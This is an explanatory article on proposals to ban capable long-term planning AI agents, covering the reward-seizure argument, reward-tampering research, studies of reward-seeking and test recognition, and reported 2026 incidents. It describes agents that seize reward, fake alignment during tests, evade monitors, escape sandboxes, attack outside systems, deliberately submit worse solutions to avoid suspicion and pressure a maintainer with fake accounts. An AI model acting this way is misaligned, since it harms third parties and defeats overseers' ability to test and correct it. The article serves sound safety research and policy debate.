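# Proposals to prohibit or restrict AI agents that plan over long horizons

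## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

In April 2024, five researchers proposed that governments forbid anyone to build a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent (LTPA), an AI system designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a goal over a long horizon. They also wanted governments to strictly control the resources needed to build one.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made the case in a three-page *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). Michael Cohen studies how advanced artificial agents behave at the University of California, Berkeley. Among his co-authors, Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield work on law and AI, Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern deep learning, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The account of the article below relies on the publisher's news release, Cohen's September 2024 interview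 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, and later papers that discuss the article, including Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025).

Existing law mostly differs from the 2024 proposal, which would stop a developer before training began. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Osogami describes it, a developer may train a very large model but must then meet certain obligations to the authorities, such as providing technical documentation.

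### The dog and the treat cupboard

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records the example Cohen gave British MPs to explain the danger. Someone trains a dog with treats, and the dog learns to do whatever brings a treat. If the dog then finds the treat cupboard, it can feed itself without doing what its owner wanted.

The dog is an agent, something that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Its training resembles reinforcement learning, a method that makes a system more likely to take actions that earn a numerical score. This score is called the reward, and it corresponds to the dog's treat. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article on Cohen's research, breaks the process into steps: the agent acts, observes the reward, learns how the reward depends on its actions, and picks the actions it expects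 to bring the most future reward. Agents of this kind could already play Go and drive cars when the article appeared.

"In future" can mean the next second or the next decade. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. Suppose the dog's owner hands out five treats a day for good behaviour, the cupboard holds 300, and the dog would have to scratch at the latch for two days, earning nothing, to open it. Over two days, obedience brings ten treats and scratching brings none, so a dog with a two-day horizon behaves. Over a month, obedience brings 150 treats and opening the cupboard brings 300, so the same dog with a one-month horizon has a reason to work on the latch and to stop its owner from fitting a better one.

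The main argument for the proposal is the fear that a capable agent with a long horizon would attempt reward seizure, which means taking control of the process that supplies its reward and protecting that control from humans. The agent's strength also matters. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine going into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats, and said the bear would probably take the treats by force.

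He thought that a system that only makes predictions has no such incentive, and that an imitation learner, a system trained to act as a human would, should be no more likely to take over the world than the person it imitates.

### From a question to a proposal

The idea of a legal ban first appeared as a question in a University of Oxford article about a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper, published in *AI Magazine*, concluded that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would end up competing with people for energy and winning. In the article, Cohen asked whether policymakers could craft laws to ensure that "we never deploy such advanced RL agents", and whether engineers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions. He thought it might be time to act, while the agents were still hypothetical.

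The earlier wording was "deploy", and a law against deploying such an agent would still let a laboratory build it, study it, and seek permission before releasing it. By 2024 Cohen and his new co-authors wanted to forbid building it. A possible reason appears in the article's one-sentence abstract, which refers to AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

In between, on 25 January 2023, Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the Commons committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Osborne was a professor of machine learning there.

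Osborne's opening position sounds different from Cohen's. He doubted that anyone would arrive at a unifying definition of AI, and wanted regulators to judge each application on its merits. He also warned that firms might dodge rules on autonomous systems by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. So the MP Tracey Crouch asked Cohen how to design rules for something that nobody can define.

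Cohen answered that "AI is the wrong concept", according to the transcript published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He said the risk came from a specific subclass of algorithms, and that rules could target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", terms he thought much easier to grasp. The rules would apply to the design of the algorithm that produced a model, so regulators would not have to examine the finished model and work out what it believed, an approach he thought less likely to succeed. He said governments would need to "regulate away certain algorithms", but an enormous set of economically valuable ones would stay legal.

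This anticipated the 2024 proposal in outline by a little over fourteen months. It did not yet distinguish strong planning agents from weak ones, although Cohen limited his warning to "superhuman" AI, which he defined as AI that does almost any task better than people do.

Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen replied that they could today, but that something much smarter than its makers would avoid raising any alarm while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject. Another MP, Aaron Bell, said the concern reminded him of the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen agreed that the two fears seemed alike at first, but said that researchers had examined the CERN worry and found no cause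 for concern, while closer study of planning agents had not resolved the concern about them.

Cohen based that reply on reasoning about incentives and had no existing dangerous agent to cite. His fellow witness, Osborne, had just illustrated how far off one seemed by saying that ChatGPT could not think of a way to join two sheets of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster. Cohen thought such an agent was at least several years away, with a small chance of something like it within five years and some chance of nothing for another 60.

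Bell's other objection was practical. A prohibition would surely have to be global, and any country could ignore it. Cohen answered with a picture:

> "Imagine that there was a button on Mars labelled 'geopolitical dominance'"

Cohen added that pressing the button actually kills everyone, and that nobody would race to Mars if everyone understood this. Osborne cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments had managed for several decades to regulate a technology that promised a similar strategic advantage. Both answers depend on governments first agreeing that the button kills. Osborne told the committee a moment later that a "massive AI arms race" was under way between the United States and China and among technology firms, so the two countries presumably did not yet share Cohen's view.

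### What Parliament and the press kept

The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* left out most of the specific proposal made at the hearing. It repeated the example of the dog and the treat cupboard and said the researchers wanted AI regulated in the same way as nuclear weapons, but it did not mention planning agents. It also quoted Osborne as calling AI a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. In the transcript, he says that *if* everyone came to understand advanced AI that way, similar frameworks might follow. The article turned a suggestion to outlaw one class of algorithms into a demand about AI as a whole, which is roughly what Cohen had told the MPs to avoid.

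The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published at the end of August, was more careful but no more specific. The MPs listed twelve challenges for policy and put existential risk last. They cited Osborne's nuclear precedent and quoted Cohen on the button, but noted that achieving a shared understanding and a system of inspection would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. They also cited sceptics, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought that talk of human-level AI crowded out every other discussion. A government white paper of March 2023 had described such risks as high impact but low probability. The committee asked ministers to address all twelve challenges, but its section on existential risk did not take up the idea of a rule against long-term planners.

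Russell, who later joined Cohen on the *Science* article, also gave evidence to the UK Parliament. He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did not yet show the ability to construct and carry out long-term plans. He thought a machine would seem to need that ability before it could use its intelligence to overcome human resistance.

### The Science article and its concessions

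The article came out on 5 April 2024. According to a database summary of Cohen and colleagues, it combined the ban with mandatory reporting and production controls, meant to keep anyone from building an LTPA unlawfully. The ban applies only to "dangerously capable" systems. As Osogami quotes the article, that term covers systems trained with enough resources "to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". A regulator would therefore need to show only that a system's training was extensive enough that it might escape human control, without proving that it could.

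Cohen described the legal core more simply when he spoke to the Center for AI Policy. The law would define long-term planning agents (LTPAs), use proxies to measure how capable a system is, and ban anyone from developing an LTPA above a set capability threshold. The rest of the proposal dealt with enforcement.

The authors did not regard the AI systems of 2024 as existentially dangerous and meant their rule for future systems. They also accepted that a prohibition would not be enough on its own and that governing advanced AI would take other institutions too. In the interview, Cohen conceded that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody yet knew how to identify or make them. The law would therefore stop some harmless systems along with the dangerous ones. Better research could reduce the number of harmless systems stopped, though he was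 not optimistic about drawing an extremely tight boundary.

Less than a year after the first concession, *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) listed long-term planning, along with deception and persuasion, among the abilities that frontier systems were "rapidly developing". This removes the reassurance in Russell's evidence, which depended on systems lacking that ability. It does not cancel the 2024 concession, because a system that can plan may still be unable to escape human control.

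Accounts of the article differ on whether the ban would be permanent. Osogami, who finds its argument compelling, reports it as saying that developers should "never" build LTPAs. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that with better theory and science the rules "should be relaxed or changed" to allow agents that people can be confident are safe. Cohen is the article's lead author, so his account is the better guide to how long the ban is meant to last. The two accounts may differ little in practice for some time, because Cohen named no date or test that would end the ban, and he said of the research needed to lift it that "we don't really have a roadmap even".

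He also knew that legislators might not be ready for a full prohibition. If one proved politically infeasible, he saw some use in export controls on the relevant hardware and in making large companies more open about their safety tests. He thought the idea might need more careful academic scrutiny before any legislature passed a law that could be sufficient.

### "Until proven safe"

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank then known as ICFG, made a very similar request before an international AI summit in South Korea. It urged the countries attending to agree that developing LTPAs "should be prohibited until proven safe".

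This call, ICFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, dates from April or May 2024, so it may have come out a few days before the *Science* article or up to several weeks after it. The PDF version, by Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), describes the Korean summit of 21–22 May 2024 as upcoming and links to a paper from April 2024. The web version opens by saying that leaders met at Bletchley Park "last week", which would date the call to November 2023, five months before the *Science* article, but this opening is probably left over from an earlier text.

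Behrens and colleagues link to a document on Cohen's website when they discuss LTPAs. Whichever of the two came first, Behrens and colleagues should count as early support for his idea, not as a second group that reached it independently.

Cohen and his co-authors would forbid only dangerously capable LTPAs. The think tank's one change was to drop that qualifier. Its recommendation does set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but uses it to decide which AI models count as high-risk and which ones developers may not release openly, not which LTPAs to ban. Read literally, its ban on LTPAs covers weak planners as well as strong ones, and would last until developers know how to build LTPAs that are "understandable, transparent, fully controllable".

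## The argument that a reward-maximizing agent would seize control

The example of the dog and the treat cupboard illustrates reward seizure but doesn't show that software would behave the same way. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) tries to derive the behaviour from stated assumptions. As Cohen summarized the result for the Center for AI Policy, an agent that met those assumptions would probably escape human control and take over human infrastructure, with human extinction a likely side effect. The paper does not predict which agents people will build.

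### The number on the box

The argument starts with a thought experiment that Michael Cohen described in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between zero and one, so nobody has to define or measure goodness. Someone points a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

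Two theories now fit everything the agent has seen. Under the box theory (Cohen's "distal" model), the reward equals the number on the box. Under the camera theory (his "proximal" model), the reward equals the number the camera records. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box theory. The camera theory passes this test and others like it. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "no observation can refute that".

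An agent that acts on the box theory tries to improve the world, while one that acts on the camera theory does best by controlling what the camera sees and keeping everyone else away from it.

Reward always reaches the agent by some physical route, whether that is a camera, a wire, or a person typing ratings at a keyboard. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by describing the goal more carefully.

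### Six assumptions

Cohen gave the podcast six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out treating the camera theory as far less plausible than the box theory.
4. It can test the two theories cheaply.
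5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

In 2024 he gave the Center for AI Policy only the first four, and added the possibility of a takeover as a condition.

To defend the assumption about hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess early what scores points, test its guesses, and spend its remaining tries using what it has learned. Cohen lists rational planning separately, even though it sounds like part of what "advanced" means, because he has designed an agent that lacks it and might be safe for that reason. He probably meant his pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible theory predicts and so avoids doing anything very new.

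The argument depends most on the assumption about the camera theory, which Cohen accepts is false for some agents. A chess program can explain its rewards very simply, as the result of winning at chess. The rival explanation requires a planet, a computer on that planet and a simulated game whose result somebody could falsify, so a rational chess program would never bother to test it. But an agent that works in the wider world already needs a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, so the camera theory adds very little complication.

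Luca, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether trainers could put paper in front of the camera a few times and teach the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer camera theory would fit the new evidence just as well. If the trainers pressed a button whenever a reward was false, the theory would be that the reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Each such lesson might make the camera theory a little more complicated, and he wanted researchers to find out whether enough lessons could make an agent dismiss it.

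Cohen thinks a highly intelligent agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. The exception is an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because even a short test takes up much of that period.

Whether an agent could seize control depends on the world as well as on the agent. Fin, the other host, pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He was more skeptical of using other AI systems as guards. If the guards also maximize reward, a more advanced agent can offer them maximal reward forever in return for doing nothing, and he saw no reason for them to refuse. The offer works only on guards that maximize reward, and Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that imitation learners would be "a completely different story".

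Cohen also gives a two-step version of the six-assumption argument. Very advanced reinforcement learners are likely to be extremely good at maximizing reward, and truly maximizing expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. Cohen calls this version not quite careful enough but basically correct. It is easier to remember, but it leaves the assumption about the camera theory implicit in the word "reward".

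### Why the agent would not stop there

An agent that has seized control and reached its maximum reward might seem to have no further use for the world's resources. Fin suggested that the agent could instead change a line of its own code, which should be much easier than seizing control.

Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down, perhaps the next day. An agent maximizing its reward over a million years has to prevent that, along with other threats such as a comet. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, and more energy can always reduce it a little further.

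Further reductions in the risk of interruption soon gain the agent very little. If a million steps remain, worth 1 each, and an interruption would make the agent lose them all, then cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds 0.9 to its expected total, less than it earns in a single step. But its reward doesn't penalize energy use, so the agent would use any energy it can spare for even a tiny gain, including energy that people need to grow food.

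### Horizon and capability together

A hypothetical example shows when trying to seize control of its reward would get an agent more reward than complying with its instructions. If the agent complies, it receives a reward of 0.9 per step. To seize control, it must first spend 20 steps receiving nothing. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95, and the agent receives 1 per step from then on. If the attempt fails, the agent receives nothing more.

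Over a horizon of *H* steps, an agent gets a reward of 0.9*H* for complying and, on average, 0.95 × (*H* − 20) for seizing control. The two are equal at 380 steps, and seizing control yields more over any longer horizon. For example, complying yields 45 over 50 steps, compared with 28.5 for seizing control, but over 1,000 steps the rewards are 900 and 931.

A less capable agent would succeed less often. If its chance of success is 0.85, it would average a reward of 0.85 per step after the attempt, compared with 0.9 for complying. The attempt would therefore lower its expected total reward, however long the horizon.

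| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Horizon beyond which seizing control pays |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | never |
| 0.91 | 1,820 steps |
| 0.95 | 380 steps |
| 0.99 | 220 steps |

This is why the 2024 proposal targets agents that are both highly capable and plan over long horizons. A ban based on only one of these criteria would also cover weak agents that have nothing to gain from trying to seize control, or strong ones whose horizon is too short to make an attempt worthwhile.

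The 380-step figure is a poor guide to what is safe, though. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with such a plan would hide its intentions and wait until a takeover was feasible. If the agent in the example can prepare during 20 steps of obedient work, it gives up no reward by preparing. Seizing control would then yield more reward than continuing to obey at any horizon longer than 20 steps, as long as the chance of success is above 0.9.

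A short horizon gives even less protection when tampering is quick and certain. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove this for an agent that can always get the maximum reward by tampering, while honest work always brings less on average. Tampering is then the best choice at any horizon, even if the agent cares only about the next reward. So a short horizon can rule out a slow and risky takeover, but it cannot protect a score that the agent can overwrite at once. However, an agent that cares only about the next reward has no reason to stop people from repairing the damage a week later.

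### From reward maximizers to all long-term planners

The 2024 proposal covers LTPAs in general, but the 2022 argument applies to only some of them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example of LTPAs in current research. He also said that nobody can validly infer a disaster from the definition of an LTPA alone.

The argument assumes an agent that learns its goal from its observations, because such an agent can tamper with what it observes. But a long-horizon planner could be convinced, for whatever reason, that its reward depends on how satisfied a certain person really is. Cohen pointed out that a takeover might then be self-defeating, since the person might not be satisfied with it. Such a planner has no reason to seize its reward.

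Bengio and colleagues have a second argument that applies to more of these planners. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A switched-off agent can rarely finish its task, and an agent with more power usually has more ways to finish it. They therefore expect sufficiently intelligent agents to seek self-preservation and power whatever their original goal. This argument is less conclusive than the one about reward. Bengio and colleagues accept that the danger would be minimal if designers could combine the agent's main goal with a perfectly specified safety goal, but they think designers cannot do this because nobody can list every unacceptable way of reaching a goal.

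For the remaining planners, Cohen can only point out that nobody can yet identify the safe ones. This may be a good reason for a temporary ban, but it is not a prediction that the agent would seize control.

### Does training by reward produce a system that seeks reward?

Developers use reward to adjust a neural network during training, but the network need not pursue reward or even represent it. The word "reward" can mislead because it suggests something the recipient already wants, like a treat given to a dog.

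Fin put this objection to Cohen, crediting the researcher Alex Turner and a follow-up post called *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. Fin instead compared training to breeding dogs, where a breeder picks the dog in a litter of ten that does a task best, breeds from it, and repeats. The dogs get better at the task, but none learns that a selection process exists, so none has any reason to take control of it.

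Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go there, even though training had rewarded it only for collecting the coin.

Cohen has two replies. First, he returns to the series of unfamiliar video games. He argues that an agent that has to discover what each new game requires must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. For Cohen, it doesn't matter whether that observation is called "reward", because the agent can interfere with it either way. Second, he asks, if a system is going to maximize reward far better than any person could, "is that really going to happen without trying?"

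Cohen would say that the agent in the coin experiment was not very advanced. A more advanced agent would try the coin after running to the end of the level and earning nothing. But an agent can correct itself only if it still receives rewards, and Cohen conceded that in some of these experiments the agent probably did not.

Fin also raised the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and fairly dumb, and has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a good model of the world, he said, could test a policy in imagined situations before they arose. He granted that a system might not become a reward maximizer in any meaningful sense if its training selected poorly and left big gaps between updates, but he expected better algorithms to make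 that less likely.

The two sides disagree more about what future training will produce than about logic. Turner's objection, as Fin presents it, shows that developers can use reinforcement learning without necessarily getting a reward-seeking agent, but not that such an agent would be safe. Cohen's replies are most convincing for an agent that must keep learning its goal while it works, and less so for a system that has finished training and receives no further reward.

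Bengio and colleagues say that a trained agent goes on acting to maximize the rewards its training taught it to expect, even if they never arrive. If it understood how its training worked, it might realize that each past success had put a high value in some memory location, and that changing this value directly would bring more reward than doing any task. They consider this the only correct lesson for an agent to draw from its training. The lesson is correct if the agent already cares about reward, but whether a trained agent does is the point in dispute.

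### Designs that remove the incentive

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had already worked on agents that would have no reason to tamper with their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the designs with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function, the program that computes the reward, mistakenly gives it for rocks. The agent can visit the user, who will correct the mistake. It can also step on special squares that change the reward function directly.

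An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function so that it pays for both rocks and diamonds, and then collects both. Everitt and colleagues examine several alternatives:

- **An agent that judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that a new function would change its behaviour.** It has no wish to make its reward easier to earn, but it also avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. It goes on collecting the wrong thing.
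- **An agent that also judges the future by its present reward function, but plans as if that function would always guide its actions.** It neither avoids the user nor touches the special squares. After the user corrects it, it collects diamonds.
- **An agent that treats the user's real wishes as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about them.** If it knows the feedback is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

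The second design comes closest to what people would want, but it is safe only if changing the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. Everitt and colleagues note that the first condition can fail because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The agent that learns the user's wishes always has a reason to learn more, so it might forcefully interrogate the user.

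All three designs concern changes to the reward function itself. Placing a sheet of paper in front of a camera changes the function's input, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They find that a combination of design principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

These results count against any claim that every capable long-term planner must seize control of its reward. They help developers much less, because the proofs apply to idealized agents that optimize exactly the objective their designers wrote down, and developers cannot yet check whether a large neural network they train does so. Cohen's offer to relax the ban as the science improves would matter most for designs like those in the proofs.

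### What trained models do

Researchers can now study real models as well as hypothetical agents. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news stories. Each model graded its own answers. In one version of the experiment, the model received that grade as its reward, while in another, an outside measure of quality set the reward.

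When the grade was the reward, the models inflated it. For summaries, the average grade was about 0.92 higher than the measured quality, on a scale from zero to one. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grade was not the reward, so overconfidence explains much of the inflation. The experiment shows that training will find an easy way to raise a score, but not that the models wanted reward, since they already produced high grades and training only had to make them more common.

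*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined a question closer to the dispute, namely whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work in training. The experiments used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

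The researchers changed each model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete its coding task.

The late model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. The early model broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In both cases, the late model sided with the grader against the company's leadership much more strongly than the early model did. This is good evidence that, in at least one training run, reinforcement learning made a model give more weight to what its grader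 rewards.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result lends some support to Cohen's question about trying, since part of the model's success seems to have depended on keeping track of the grader.

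None of this amounts to a model seizing control of its reward. The tasks in the o3 study were mostly short, and the increase between the early and late models was smaller and less certain on a set of agentic coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Cohen's argument is about the first kind of model. The second could be just as dangerous, but it would have no reason to guard its reward once it no longer needed approval.

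### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, investigated without payment from OpenAI and found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

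The attack followed a longer run of misbehaviour. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents had also escaped from restricted test environments, broken into OpenAI's own systems and sometimes tried to hide what they were doing. Others had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

These incidents make parts of the 2022 argument easier to believe. Agents worked together for days against their developer's wishes and got into systems that people were trying to protect. This rules out the objection that software could never do such things.

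For this argument, the agents' purpose matters more than their skill. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* begins its lessons for alignment with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and calls it a common problem in training and evaluations. An agent that steals the answers to a test is reward hacking, but it has not seized control of its reward. An agent may break into a system as a step towards either, or because it is persistently trying to finish a task.

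The incidents recorded earlier in the year were milder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in a version from before the July attack, lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. In five, those steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25.

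Cohen's argument predicts that a rational agent with a long horizon would do nothing suspicious until it could win. The agents in these incidents acted too early or too openly to fit that prediction. Their behaviour may still be an early sign of such an agent, because a system can seek reward badly before it learns to seek it well. The argument is hard to test, because a record with no incidents would fit it too.

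### If the argument fails for language models

Cohen never considered language models clear examples of the agents he feared. In 2024 he told the Center for AI Policy that they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose strength came from imitating human text. He called the mixture an "unholy hybrid". Højmark and colleagues report that the leading companies have continued to scale up reinforcement learning massively, so his description probably fits newer models less well.

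If language models never become reward maximizers, however much reinforcement learning they receive, the 2022 argument would still apply to any agent that did maximize reward over a long horizon. A law against building such an agent would still have a purpose, but it would do less good, because the leading companies might not be building that kind of system.

Supporters would need other reasons to justify stopping a capable language model that plans over a long horizon. They could argue that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, and they could point to the incidents of 2026, which are worrying whether or not the agents cared about reward. These reasons support the claim that such a system *might* take control if it could, but not that it *would*. The case for a ban then depends much more on how likely a takeover is and how much people would lose by waiting.

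Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of catastrophe is unknown and appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should evaluate a severe risk carefully before taking it.

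## Why the proposals do not accept safety tests as proof

Cohen and his co-authors saw no way to test a long-term planning agent both safely and informatively if it might be able to escape human control. They therefore rejected testing, the usual way to evaluate a risky product, as a basis for licensing such agents. Under that approach, a government would let a developer train an agent, see whether it misbehaves when it has the chance, and license it if it does not.

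### The dilemma

A tester can check whether an agent would escape by giving it a real opportunity, but a capable agent might succeed and cause the disaster the test was supposed to prevent. It is safer to fake the opportunity, for instance by running the agent on a simulated network where its actions have no effect outside. If the agent sees through this, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, it can easily work out that only agents that pass will reach the real world, so "I'd better pretend to be aligned". A safe agent would pass too, so the tester can't tell from a pass whether the agent is safe or pretending.

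Cohen expected fake opportunities to work for a while. He imagined hundreds of papers, over several years, showing that a technique worked on the most advanced agents of the day, and called it "totally predictable" that the whole field would be irrelevant to agents that can recognize a test. Every success would come from an agent that had not noticed the test, so a long record of success, which normally gives engineers more trust in a method, would provide little evidence about how the first agent to notice would behave.

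An agent can behave differently in a test without scheming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volkswagen cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. People wrote that software on purpose, but the paper also gives an example that nobody designed. Researchers who were evolving digital organisms wanted to weed out the fast replicators, so they measured replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those.

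### How much a passed test is worth

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that thinks there is a 50% chance its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that the assistant would prefer to put security holes in the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if they reveal no holes, and then uses it for 10,000 real tasks.

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant puts a flaw in 1% of its work, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of getting through a test of 1,000 tasks without a flaw is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass is very strong evidence that an assistant is not misaligned in this way.

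Now suppose the assistant can choose how often to misbehave but cannot tell tests from real work. If it misbehaves with probability *p*, it passes with probability (1 − *p*)^1,000 and then leaves 10,000*p* holes in real code on average. The product of the two, which is the expected number of holes, is largest when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and leaves about ten holes if it does. Testing still helps here, because it usually catches the assistant and limits the number of holes when it doesn't.

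An assistant that recognizes every test behaves perfectly until its release, so even after it passes 1,000 tests, the company is no more certain that it is safe than it was before testing.

| A misaligned assistant | Its chance of passing | Chance that an assistant is misaligned, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| chooses its rate, cannot recognize tests | 37% | 27% |
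| recognizes every test | 100% | 50% |

Tests can be nearly as unreliable when the assistant only sometimes recognizes real use. If it expects to eventually see a sign that could only occur in real use, its best plan may be to behave well whenever that sign is missing. It then passes every test, however many are run. Realistic tests are therefore not enough, because testers must also be able to fake everything the assistant sees in real use.

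Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying results from such simple models directly to real systems. The models do show that an agent's ability to tell a test from real work matters most.

### How well models recognize tests

Language models can tell tests from real use fairly well, and newer models do it better. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

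Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. They treat the result as an upper bound on how often models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one without being asked. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

In a separate comparison, six models judged coding sessions drawn from real use, and about half of their answers wrongly identified the session as a test. This is mildly reassuring, because an agent that often mistakes real work for a test has a reason to behave during real work. But it would not stop an agent that waits to misbehave until it is sure the work is real.

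Models sometimes write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers using tools that read a model's internal activity also found unwritten suspicion of a test in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that this unwritten suspicion was most common in the tests most relevant here, such as those on resisting shutdown.

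### The British tests of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced both sides of Cohen's dilemma in 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing how well agents could hack when they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were switched off. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, covers 122 runs of two hacking exercises in late July. In 19 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

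In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs and notes that AISI no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests.

AISI knew that its agents were online, but a tester can also run a dangerous test while intending to run a harmless one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems in all four. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases.

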